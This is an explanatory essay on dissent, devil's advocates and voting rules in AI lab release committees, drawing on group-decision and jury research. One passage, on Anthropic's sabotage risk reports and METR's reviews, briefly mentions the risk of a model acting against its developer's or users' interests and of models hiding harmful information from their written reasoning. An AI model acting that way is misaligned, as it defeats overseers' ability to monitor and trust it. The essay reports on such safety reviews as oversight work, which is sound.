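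7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 49/9

For each member, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the model is safe, so all five favour release in the first round of opinions. Each may take the other four opinions as confirmation, though all five rest mainly on the same three results. If the members pooled all eight results, the odds would be about 5 to 1 that the model is dangerous.

Giving more weight to the most confident members would not help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a criminal case with the same structure, in which everyone knows the same two incriminating facts and each person knows a different exonerating one. The group still convicts if it weights votes by confidence, but it may acquit if members share all their evidence.

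Now suppose one member objects. On their own evidence, this member also thinks the model is probably safe, but they consider a 16% chance of danger too high and describe the worrying result behind that estimate. This lowers the odds of safety to 7 to 3 for the other four, so nobody has changed sides yet. But the committee is now talking about what went wrong in testing, and a second member mentions a worrying result too.

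| Worrying results mentioned so far | Odds of safety for a member who has mentioned theirs | Odds of safety for a member who hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 5 to 1 |
| One | About 5 to 1 | 7 to 3 |
| Two | 7 to 3 | Even |
| Three | Even | 3 to 7 |
| Four | 3 to 7 | About 1 to 5 |
| Five | About 1 to 5 | – |

Once four members have spoken, all five think the model is more likely dangerous than safe. The objector's result is no stronger than anyone else's and would not have changed the decision on its own. If the others had responded by repeating the three reassuring results, the group would have released the model.

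Members of a real committee would have more information in common than this, since they would all know of any worrying result in SAG's Capabilities Report. The group is most likely to miss facts left out of the report, such as a tester's impression that another week of testing would have broken the safeguards.

### When the dissenter is wrong too

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to start this kind of exchange, but found no evidence that it did. In some groups, they gave two members information that favoured B and the other two information that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups discovered that A was best, compared with 24% of the groups in which everyone's information favoured B, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven groups that succeeded all happened to start with at least two supporters of A. Later researchers calculated that the students' actual opinions split as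 planned in at most 15 of 57 groups, so this was a weak test.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, ran a better experiment with 135 groups of three students. Each group had to choose one of four applicants for a job as an airline pilot. The best applicant had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But in most groups, each student learned only three of the best applicant's strengths and all three weaknesses, while learning all four strengths and only two weaknesses of each other applicant.

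The students memorised their information, wrote down which applicant they preferred and handed in their sheets. The experimenters then used these preferences to form groups with different patterns of disagreement, so the dissenters really held their views, unlike an assigned devil's advocate. They told the groups that one applicant was clearly the best and that their decision had to be unanimous.

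| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong applicant | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong applicant, the third another wrong one | 28% |
| Each preferred a different wrong applicant | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong applicant, the third the best one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong applicants, the third the best one | 59% |

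When all three members initially agreed on the wrong applicant, 2 of 28 groups went on to choose the best one. When the members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 groups did. That difference was barely statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the groups that disagreed still failed. There is stronger evidence that it helps to have one member who favours the best applicant, as 26 of 42 such groups chose correctly. Those members knew no more than anyone else and could not initially prove they were right. A lone dissenter helped about as much as having all three members favour different applicants.

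In the videotaped discussions, unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the available facts. One of them exchanged no facts at all. Its members named their preferences, saw that they matched and stopped. Groups with dissent talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, and their members learned almost twice as many new facts from one another. Everyone in these groups contributed more, and the dissenters didn't supply noticeably more information than the people they disagreed with. Facts about the best applicant came out even when nobody had supported that applicant.

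Charlan Nemeth, who varied Moscovici's colour experiment, has long argued that much of a dissenter's value lies in widening other people's attention. In *Minority Influence Theory*, Nemeth reports that people who meet with dissent search for more information and consider more options, even when the dissenter is wrong. Nemeth calls this divergent thinking, and it includes weighing options that neither side has proposed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that much of the earlier evidence came from individuals who learned of a differing opinion, for instance on a sheet of paper, and may not apply to groups that have to argue the matter out. Their own experiment used groups that did, and a quarter of the groups in which nobody at first supported the best applicant chose that applicant.

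Unlike these groups, a release committee may have only two options, to ship or to hold. In that case, anyone who opposes a mistaken consensus is necessarily right. The finding about mistaken dissenters applies only when there are more options, such as a limited release, extra safeguards or another month of testing. An evaluator might then object because of biological risk when the real problem is in the hacking tests.

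The student groups also had to agree unanimously, so two members could not outvote the third. SAG's published rules don't require unanimity, so its chair could end the discussion without it.

When the evidence is less clear-cut, a group may also need more than one dissenter. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, where the best option stood out less, groups with a lone dissenter chose it 5% of the time, compared with 50% for groups in which all three members disagreed. The comparison favours the groups with three-way disagreement, because they always included a supporter of the best option.

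Because the experimenters designed these tasks to make the majority wrong, the results can't show how often a dissenter talks a group out of a good decision. A lab would also need to count needless delays to learn whether objections improve its releases overall.

### When the facts come out but don't change the decision

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the same full information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.56 between the quality of a group's decision and how much of its members' unique information they pooled, but only 0.25 between decision quality and the share of discussion spent on that information. Decision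 quality therefore seems to depend more on how many of the hidden facts a group covers than on how much of the discussion it spends on them. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) likewise found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information a group discussed.

However, group members can hear a fact and still not give it proper weight. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and colleagues that almost half of all groups would fail to solve hidden profiles even if members shared all their information, because people judge new facts by whether they fit their existing preference. In the committee example, a member who had already decided to ship might call the biology test's early end a technicality.

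Groups make worse decisions when members announce their preferences at the start. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010), people who learned their colleagues' preferences first paid less attention to the information that followed. According to Nicholson and colleagues, 61% of participants found the best option when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did, even if one of the others favoured the right answer. Among groups that met face to face, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts first and 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

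An objector should therefore probably describe a test result before saying how they would vote. If they start with "I'm against this launch," colleagues learn that someone disagrees, which is better than false unanimity, but they may also start counting who is on each side. Colleagues can check a statement like "The biology test stopped after two days."

### What disagreement costs

The extra discussion in the pilot experiment took only about 11 minutes, but strangers in a laboratory don't have to work together the next day. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that genuine dissent can make established groups less cohesive and lead members to withdraw from the work. In a 2003 meta-analysis, De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more conflict performed worse, whether the conflict was personal or about the task. De Wit, Greer and Jehn combined 116 studies in 2012 and found that personal conflict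 went with worse results, but disagreement about the task had no strong link with poor performance. The link between task disagreement and performance looked more positive in top management teams, in studies that measured the quality of decisions, and where task disagreement was less closely tied to personal conflict.

A release committee has some of those advantages because its members are senior and its job is to make decisions. But an objection to a launch can easily sound like an accusation that colleagues were careless, especially to the people who ran the tests or built the safeguards.

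Dissent may also harm the dissenter. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated a partner as more competent when the partner's facts supported what they already believed. A member who raises the most useful fact may therefore seem less competent if it contradicts what the others believe. De Dreu and Beersma note that groups often direct much of their talk at pressing a dissenter to change, and sometimes exclude that person. While a committee is pressing the dissenter, its other members are not reporting what they found.

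SAG members also have less reason to go back through their test logs if they expect the chief executive to launch regardless. This would fit De Dreu and West's finding that dissent made little difference in teams without a real share in decisions. That finding is suggestive at best because, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, such studies ask people to recall how much they disagreed, and people's ideas about what makes a good team may influence their answers.

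### Improving a decision without winning the argument

Suppose an evaluator wants to hold back a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon. The committee rejects the argument, perhaps rightly. But while answering it, a colleague mentions that the longest hacking test crashed and nobody reran it. The committee orders a new run and limits the first release to a few customers. The objection improved the decision even though the committee rejected it.

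An objector can make colleagues more likely to share facts they would otherwise leave out by asking each of them which test result troubled them most. Colleagues can answer without opposing the launch, and SAG could respond to their answers with a deep dive or stricter conditions without accepting the objector's overall view.

The objector also has to notice when someone else has raised a more important fact. An evaluator who keeps pressing the point about biology after the committee has learned about the crashed test may lead it to reopen an argument it has already settled.

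## Genuine disagreement compared with an assigned devil's advocate

If a release committee has no sincere dissenter, a lab might appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours, whether or not they believe what they say. The term comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Nemeth recounts in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that the Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church listened to Hitchens and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

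### The same arguments with and without the role

Nemeth had doubted for years that role-play could replace real dissent, and in 1998 she and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test whether it could. The participants sat in groups of four at a partitioned table and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in an injury case, choosing among eight bands from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone's initial position was below $150,000.

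The experimenters wrote all the messages that participants saw from the other group members. Each participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low award. The remaining member agreed in some groups and argued for a high award in others. Where that member dissented, participants learned either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

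Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown, who published the experiment in 2001 as *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, also reported that sincere dissent changed more attitudes.

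A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured how well people solved a problem after encountering each kind of dissent. Groups of four discussed a management issue for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed objections from a script. In some groups, the accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter. The other groups knew that the accomplice was playing devil's advocate. Of these, some did not know the accomplice's real opinion, some knew that the accomplice agreed with the majority, and some knew that the accomplice believed the objections.

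Afterwards, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. Those who had met the sincere dissenter produced more solutions and did better on a measure that combined number and quality. None of the three versions of the devil's advocate produced better results than the others. The benefit disappeared if the experimenter had asked for the objections, even when everyone knew that the accomplice believed them.

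The evidence for this surprising result is thin. Nemeth's account for general readers omits the number of participants. This matters most for the claim that the three versions were equally weak, because a small experiment could easily miss a moderate difference between them. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either study. *Making better decisions in groups* and *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* both report that sincere dissent tends to work better than contrived dissent, but they draw on earlier research. Participants in Nemeth's experiments also wrote their lists alone, so the results concern what individuals thought after a discussion, and a committee's decision might not improve along with its members' thinking.

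### Why being asked to object might matter

Some of the difference is what a sensible listener would expect. In the earlier cascade example, the odds that the model is safe are 49 to 9 after two favourable findings. If a third member sincerely objects, the others can infer an unfavourable finding:

49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3

A devil's advocate would object whatever the examination showed. The objection is therefore just as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, and the odds don't move:

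49/9 × 1 = 49/9

Colleagues can learn from the content of an assigned devil's advocate's argument, but not from the fact that someone made it. This can't explain why a devil's advocate who openly believed the objections did no better than one who didn't, because listeners had the same information about the believing advocate's opinion as about the sincere dissenter's.

Nemeth suggests that a role-player shows no courage, and that people treat the conversation differently because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part. Nemeth also makes the second point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Even an advocate who believes the objections takes no social risk by voicing them, and has instructions to keep voicing them however good the replies are. These explanations fit the results, but Nemeth proposed them after seeing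 the results. Neither comparison tested the lack of risk separately from the inability to change position.

Outside the laboratory, role-players may also argue less well than genuine dissenters. Nemeth ruled this out by scripting the same words for both. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue points they did not believe, and so produced superficial counterarguments. An engineer who thinks a model is safe and has an afternoon to prepare the case against it will probably stop at the first few plausible objections, while a worried evaluator may have been collecting objections for weeks.

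### What an assigned critic adds to a group without one

Management researchers have usually compared a devil's advocate with no critic at all, rather than with a genuine dissenter. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups worked towards consensus. In others, half the members drew up a recommendation and the other half criticised it. A third set used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics must also offer a rival plan based on different assumptions. Both kinds of structured conflict led to better recommendations, and better assumptions behind them, than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

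Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. Studies disagree about which form of assigned conflict is best. Schweiger and colleagues found that dialectical inquiry uncovered better assumptions than devil's advocacy. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse among 25 groups working on a complex planning task, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer.

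These findings are compatible with Nemeth's if sincere dissent is better than role-play and role-play is better than nothing. The one tension is with Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for their own view. If that always happened, assigned critics should make decisions worse. But someone defending a plan may also notice and fix its flaws, and so end up with a better plan and more attached to it. Schweiger and colleagues judged the plans, while Nemeth's team counted people's thoughts. In a release decision, a devil's advocate might get a committee to add monitoring to a launch it had already settled on, yet make the members surer that they should launch.

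Two experiments tested both kinds of dissent in groups whose members talked to each other. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members privately favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether groups sought out information that supported their favoured option and neglected the rest. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. The participants came from companies and public organisations, so they are a closer match for lab staff than students are. The members' confidence partly explained the effect, so disagreement may help a committee by making it less sure of itself.

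*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used the same kind of design to study why groups persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less likely to escalate. A formal role may therefore help a group use a disagreement it already has, perhaps by giving a doubter an excuse to speak, but it seems less able to create disagreement. The researchers also questioned how rational the groups' behaviour was, since backing away from a failing option isn't always the right choice.

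A lab that has spent months and a lot of money training a model is tempted to commit further to it. On this evidence, the lab should first make sure the committee includes someone with real doubts, and only then consider assigning anyone to act as critic.

### How George Ball became the official dissenter

A group can also turn a sincere dissenter into a devil's advocate. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the US State Department, opposed the growing American war in Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum challenging its assumptions, and he kept arguing his case in later memoranda and in meetings with President Lyndon Johnson. In July 1965 Johnson heard Ball's case for cutting American losses, and a week later he announced an increase in US forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

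In his 1968 article *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the administration, wrote that once Ball began to express doubts, colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him as their devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, which let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let the others feel that they had given the case for withdrawal a full hearing, while the escalation continued.

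Ball's memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), gives a different reason for the label. Ball wrote that Johnson used it so that outsiders who heard of the objections would not conclude that the president's senior advisers disagreed. Ball accepted that this offered some protection, but resented later writers who treated his long and sincere effort to end the war as a formal exercise.

Ball was therefore in much the same position as Nemeth's accomplice who believed the objections but had also been assigned the role. The parallel is limited, because Johnson feared the political cost of losing South Vietnam and most of his senior advisers favoured escalation, so Ball might have lost even without the label. The label also had some value for Ball, who kept access to the president until he resigned in September 1966. A safety evaluator may face a similar trade-off if a chief executive starts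 to introduce them, fondly, as the person who always worries. They will probably still be invited to the meeting, but colleagues will know in advance what they are going to say.

### Critics that labs already use

Several jobs at AI labs involve criticism, and they differ in how closely they resemble a devil's advocate.

| Critic | Does the critic believe the objection? | Can the critic change position? | Can the lab ignore the critic? |
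|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | It hardly matters if the attack works | Yes, if a fix stops the attack | It can call the attack unimportant, but others can repeat it |
| Anthropic's stress-testing team | Yes, as far as readers can tell; named staff sign the review | Yes | Yes, but readers can see the disagreement |
| Outside evaluator, such as METR | Yes, as far as readers can tell | Yes, and it can publish both views | Yes, at some cost to the lab's reputation |
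| Language model told to object | Listeners have no reason to assume so | It can respond to replies, but its instructions are to challenge | Very easily |

Red teams try to defeat a plan or break a system. Nemeth doubts that they can replace real dissent in a debate, because the participants are still playing a role. At a lab, though, red-teamers mostly attack the model. If one of them gets the model to give instructions for making a weapon, colleagues can run the same prompt and see the result, so the attacker's sincerity matters little. It matters more when the red team fails to break the model and has to judge whether a better attacker would have succeeded.

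Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has a broader task. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act against its developer's or users' interests in a way that contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic also published a separate internal review, signed by their colleagues Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an outside review by METR.

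These reviewers were assigned to look for faults but were free to reach their own conclusions. In both reviews, they endorsed the assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism and chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. Readers can therefore see where the reviewers disagreed, which they couldn't have done if the two sides had negotiated a single text. But because the reviewers accepted the main conclusion, the exercise can't show what Anthropic would have done if the reviewers had called the risk unacceptable.

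The reviews also came too late to affect the launch. The work took about six months, and the report appeared in the autumn for a model released in May (Bowman, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, 2025). Anthropic described the report as a pilot that its policy did not yet rely on. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic planned to publish the sabotage report much sooner, shortly after the launch, but readers would still be judging a decision the company had already made.

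The reviewers had more effect on how Anthropic works. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes the company's admission that METR's questions exposed "internal miscommunications" about whether training might have taught the models to keep harmful information out of their written reasoning. Anthropic added that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices. An outsider can evidently uncover a mistake by asking a real question, without opposing anything.

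METR also has a way to change its position without erasing its first objection. It reviewed Anthropic's original Opus 4.6 report of February 11, 2026, and reviewed it again after revisions on March 3. METR published both reviews and recommended the review of the original. It did the same in May for a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. This lets Anthropic get credit for responding to criticism while readers can still see what METR first thought.

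The two reviews are not entirely independent, however. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal team's review of the pilot report. For Opus 4.6, METR also received a draft of the internal team's review, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. If both reviewers accept a claim, the second acceptance may add less evidence than it seems to, like a later vote in a cascade. METR also had to take many of the company's answers on trust.

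Anthropic had its own model Claude review its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) worried that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up managing the measurements, and noted that Claude's review raises the same concern. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude also judged that an incident Anthropic had redacted was important and that the company could publish it in some form. A model can evidently produce criticism that is awkward for its developer. But the report is about whether Claude models are misaligned, so a Claude model is a poor choice as the only reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so.

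### Language models as devil's advocates

A lab can have a language model play devil's advocate at every meeting, so that no person has to risk being unpopular. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model challenged the conclusions of teams making risk predictions. The teams looked at the information more carefully and, under some conditions, made better decisions.

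The largest recent experiment used a hidden profile. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job by text chat. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarise it, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for another candidate when agreement seemed to come too quickly. It did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best.

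Fifteen of 46 groups chose correctly without the model, compared with 26 of 46 with it, whether it wrote to each member privately or to the whole group. When it wrote to the whole group, members also shared more of the facts about the best candidate that only one of them had known, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

The experiment can't isolate the devil's advocate's effect, because the same groups also received summaries and encouragement. Group members also genuinely disagreed from the start, since each member's information pointed to a different candidate. That resembles the combination that worked for Greitemeyer and colleagues. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from holdouts joining a majority that was already right. A release committee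 whose members all initially favour the launch would be a harder test.

Differences in rank seem even harder to overcome. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the junior instructions that led them to favour a different option. In one condition, a language model posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view. Juniors' average satisfaction with the process was 4.92 in this condition, compared with 3.79 without the model. One junior said the model's objections made them feel less alone, which recalls the relief Asch's subjects got from an ally. But across the experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

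In another condition, the junior could send the model a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Satisfaction fell to 2.92, and juniors felt less safe and more marginalised than without any model, although Lee and colleagues had expected the anonymity to make them feel safer. The juniors watched the seniors pass over their arguments, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

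The participants were only acting as seniors and juniors, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions got worse. It still gives labs some reason to be cautious about using a model to pass on employees' objections anonymously. This spares the employee the risk of speaking up, but colleagues may treat a sincere warning as one more automated counterargument.

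## What one vote can do under different decision rules

A dissenter who persuades nobody can still stop a release if the rules give one objection enough weight. If six of seven reviewers want to launch a model and the seventh objects, the outcome depends on the lab's decision rule.

| Decision rule | What happens when one of seven reviewers objects |
|---|---|
| Advice to a single decider | The decider chooses whether to launch |
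| Majority vote | The launch goes ahead |
| Unanimity to release | The launch stops |
| Veto for one named person | The launch stops only if the objector is that person |

OpenAI's SAG advises a single decider, the chief executive. A unanimity rule would give each SAG member a veto, including any who were mistaken.

### When one vote decides the outcome

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the decision. Suppose a committee has n members and k objections are enough to block a release. One member's vote is then pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members object. If each of them objects with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of this is:

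C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The first term is the number of ways to pick k − 1 objectors from n − 1 people.

Suppose seven reviewers examine a model independently, and one objection blocks its release. Each reviewer objects to an unsafe model with probability 0.4 and to a safe one with probability 0.05. All seven miss an unsafe model with probability 0.6⁷, or about 3%, so the committee stops about 97% of unsafe models. But all seven approve a safe model with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so the committee also stops about 30% of safe models.

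If blocking takes two objections, the committee no longer stops a model to which exactly one reviewer objects. For an unsafe model, the chance of stopping it becomes:

1 − 0.6⁷ − 7 × 0.4 × 0.6⁶ = 0.84

| What blocks a release | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped | Chance that a given reviewer's vote is pivotal (unsafe model) | Chance that it is pivotal (safe model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
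| One objection (unanimity to release) | 97% | 30% | 5% | 74% |
| Two objections | 84% | 4% | 19% | 23% |
| Four objections (majority vote) | 29% | 0.02% | 28% | 0.2% |
| The objection of one named reviewer | 40% | 5% | 100% for that reviewer, 0% for the rest | The same |

The majority vote catches fewer unsafe models than any single reviewer would alone. Each reviewer misses the danger 60% of the time, so those who notice it are usually outnumbered. If dangerous flaws are hard to find, reviewers who find them will tend to be outvoted at a lab that decides releases by majority.

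Under the one-objection rule, a single reviewer's vote changes the outcome for only 5% of unsafe models, because someone else nearly always objects too. A reviewer with a doubt that is awkward to raise may be tempted to leave it to a colleague, but the 97% figure holds only if nobody does that. A single vote changes the outcome for 74% of safe models, so a reviewer who raises a false alarm is usually the only one causing the delay.

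The same numbers determine how strongly a lone objection counts as evidence. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote. Each objection multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.4/0.05, or 8, and each approval multiplies them by 0.6/0.95. With one objection and six approvals, the odds are about 2 to 1 that the model is safe. With two objections and five approvals, they are about 6 to 1 that it is unsafe. A second objector therefore matters even if the committee's members feel no social pressure.

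### Shared blind spots

These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose that one unsafe model in three has a flaw that none of them can see, perhaps because they all rely on the same report, and that each reviewer objects to 60% of the other unsafe models. Each still objects to 40% of unsafe models overall, but the committee now stops 67% of them if one objection is enough, 65% if it takes two, and 47% if it takes four.

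The majority vote does better than before because people who share blind spots also tend to notice the same dangers. The one-objection rule loses most of its advantage, while its false alarm rate stays at 30%. Adding one reviewer who runs different tests could raise the 67%, whereas adding seven more who read the same report could not.

### What delay and harm cost

The best rule depends on how the cost of releasing an unsafe model, H, compares with the cost of delaying a safe one, D. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe and the reviewers are independent again. A committee that moves from two objections to one stops another 13.1% of unsafe models and delays another 25.7% of safe ones. The change is worthwhile if:

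0.1 × 0.131 × H > 0.9 × 0.257 × D

One objection should be enough to block a release when H, the harm from releasing an unsafe model, is more than about 18 times D, the harm from delaying a safe one. If H is between about 1.4 and 18 times D, the committee should require two objections. A majority vote makes sense only if H is about a tenth of D or less. With the shared blind spot, the threshold for letting one objection decide rises from 18 to about 200 times D, because the committee gains so little by acting on the first objection without waiting for a second.

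OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. If every unsafe release caused $300 billion in damage and a needless delay cost $1 billion, H would be 300 times D and one objection should be enough to delay a release. If only one unsafe release in a hundred did that much damage, H would be three times D and the lab should require two. People who disagree about the right rule may be disagreeing about how often an unsafe release would cause that much damage, which nobody knows how to measure.

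### When unanimity changes how people vote

So far the reviewers have voted honestly whatever the rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that jurors might not do so when a conviction has to be unanimous. Under that rule, a juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who thinks this through will see that so many votes to convict would be strong evidence of guilt, and may vote to convict despite having doubts.

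The same reasoning can lead a reviewer to withhold an objection. Suppose all seven reviewers must approve a release, one model in ten is unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as a needless delay. A reviewer should then object whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. One reviewer finds signs of danger that, on their own, raise the chance to 47%. But the objection matters only if the other six approve, and if those six are voting honestly, their approval lowers the chance to 5%, so the worried reviewer approves too.

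Worried reviewers can't all approve every time, because the other six approvals would then mean nothing. If they all follow the same strategy and none can do better by departing from it, each worried reviewer objects about 80% of the time. The committee then releases 6.6% of unsafe models, compared with 2.8% under honest voting. With 14 reviewers, the figure rises to 8%, whereas honest voting would bring it below 0.1%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* adds that under unanimity this risk does not approach zero as the jury grows.

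The example depends on the harm being nine times as bad as a delay. If it were more than 18 times as bad, a worried reviewer should object even after taking six approvals into account, so the argument is weaker when a release could be catastrophic.

The reviewers in the example also can't talk to each other, and an objection is final. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds two features of real trials, limited communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. Coughlan found general conditions under which either one makes honest voting a stable strategy, and unanimity then performs better than any other voting rule. If jurors need unanimity to acquit as well as to convict, a juror's vote also matters when all the others want to acquit, so the juror can't assume that the others saw signs of guilt. A lab could create a similar situation by treating a split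 committee as a reason for more testing.

Discussion helps less if members want different things. Coughlan showed that in the standard model, jurors won't share everything honestly if they might still disagree after discussion. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) found in *Consistency and Communication in Committees* that members can be honest despite such conflicts when the model also represents how consistent their information is. A safety evaluator and a product manager who disagree about how bad a delay would be may each slant what they tell the committee, but these models don't imply that they must.

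### What happens to dissenting jurors

Juries provide evidence of what people do under these rules. Povilonis (2026) reports that in serious criminal cases, 49 US states require a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit. If the jurors can't agree, the result is a hung jury, so every juror has a veto.

For a study published in 1966, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed their first ballots. According to Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, the verdict that most jurors favoured on the first ballot became the final verdict over 90% of the time. This figure may understate a dissenter's influence, because juries often talk at length before they vote, as Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) point out in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*. A juror who starts out in the minority but persuades enough others before the first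 ballot is counted as part of the majority.

Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, surveyed jurors from 367 felony trials in four American courts and asked what verdict each would have given as a "one-person jury". By their most cautious measure, 38% of juries included at least one juror who privately disagreed with the outcome. Of 351 such jurors, 82 (23%) held out until the jury hung, and the rest gave way, though any of them could have prevented the verdict.

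Some of the jurors who gave way had probably come to agree with the majority. More than 40% of them reported changing their minds during deliberations, and some may have understood the question as asking what they had thought beforehand. Even so, many people with a veto evidently don't use it. Half of the hung juries had three or more dissenters, which fits the earlier evidence that people resist a majority more easily when someone else does too.

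For their book *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington tested what happens when the majority does not need the dissenters' votes. They showed a three-hour film of a re-enacted murder trial to 69 mock juries, each with 12 members from real jury pools in Massachusetts, and varied how many jurors had to agree on a verdict. Saltzburg (1985) reports the results in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*.

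| | 12 votes needed | 10 votes needed | 8 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deliberation | 138 minutes | 103 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Hung juries, out of 23 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Verdicts of first-degree murder | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Average number of jurors opposing the verdict | 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

When a verdict didn't require every juror's vote, members of small factions spoke less and large factions gained supporters faster. Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, reports that the researchers suggested large factions turned to bullying because they no longer had to answer every objection. In over 30% of the juries that had to be unanimous, the final outcome differed from the verdict the eight-person faction had supported. Under an eight-vote rule, those juries could have returned the verdict they later abandoned.

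The researchers' legal experts considered first-degree murder too harsh a verdict on the facts, and only juries that could outvote their dissenters reached it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's warning about unanimity would imply the opposite. But Saltzburg thinks a reasonable jury could have reached any of the available verdicts. By chance, 28% of jurors in the ten-vote juries also favored first-degree murder at the start, compared with 21% in the juries that had to be unanimous.

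Saltzburg also points out that almost all the jurors seem to have served before. They may have known that unanimity was the norm and assumed that the researchers wanted them to stop once they had enough votes. Saltzburg thinks a fairer test would have instructed jurors to consider the minority's arguments carefully before returning a verdict. A committee chair could give the same instruction without giving anyone a veto.

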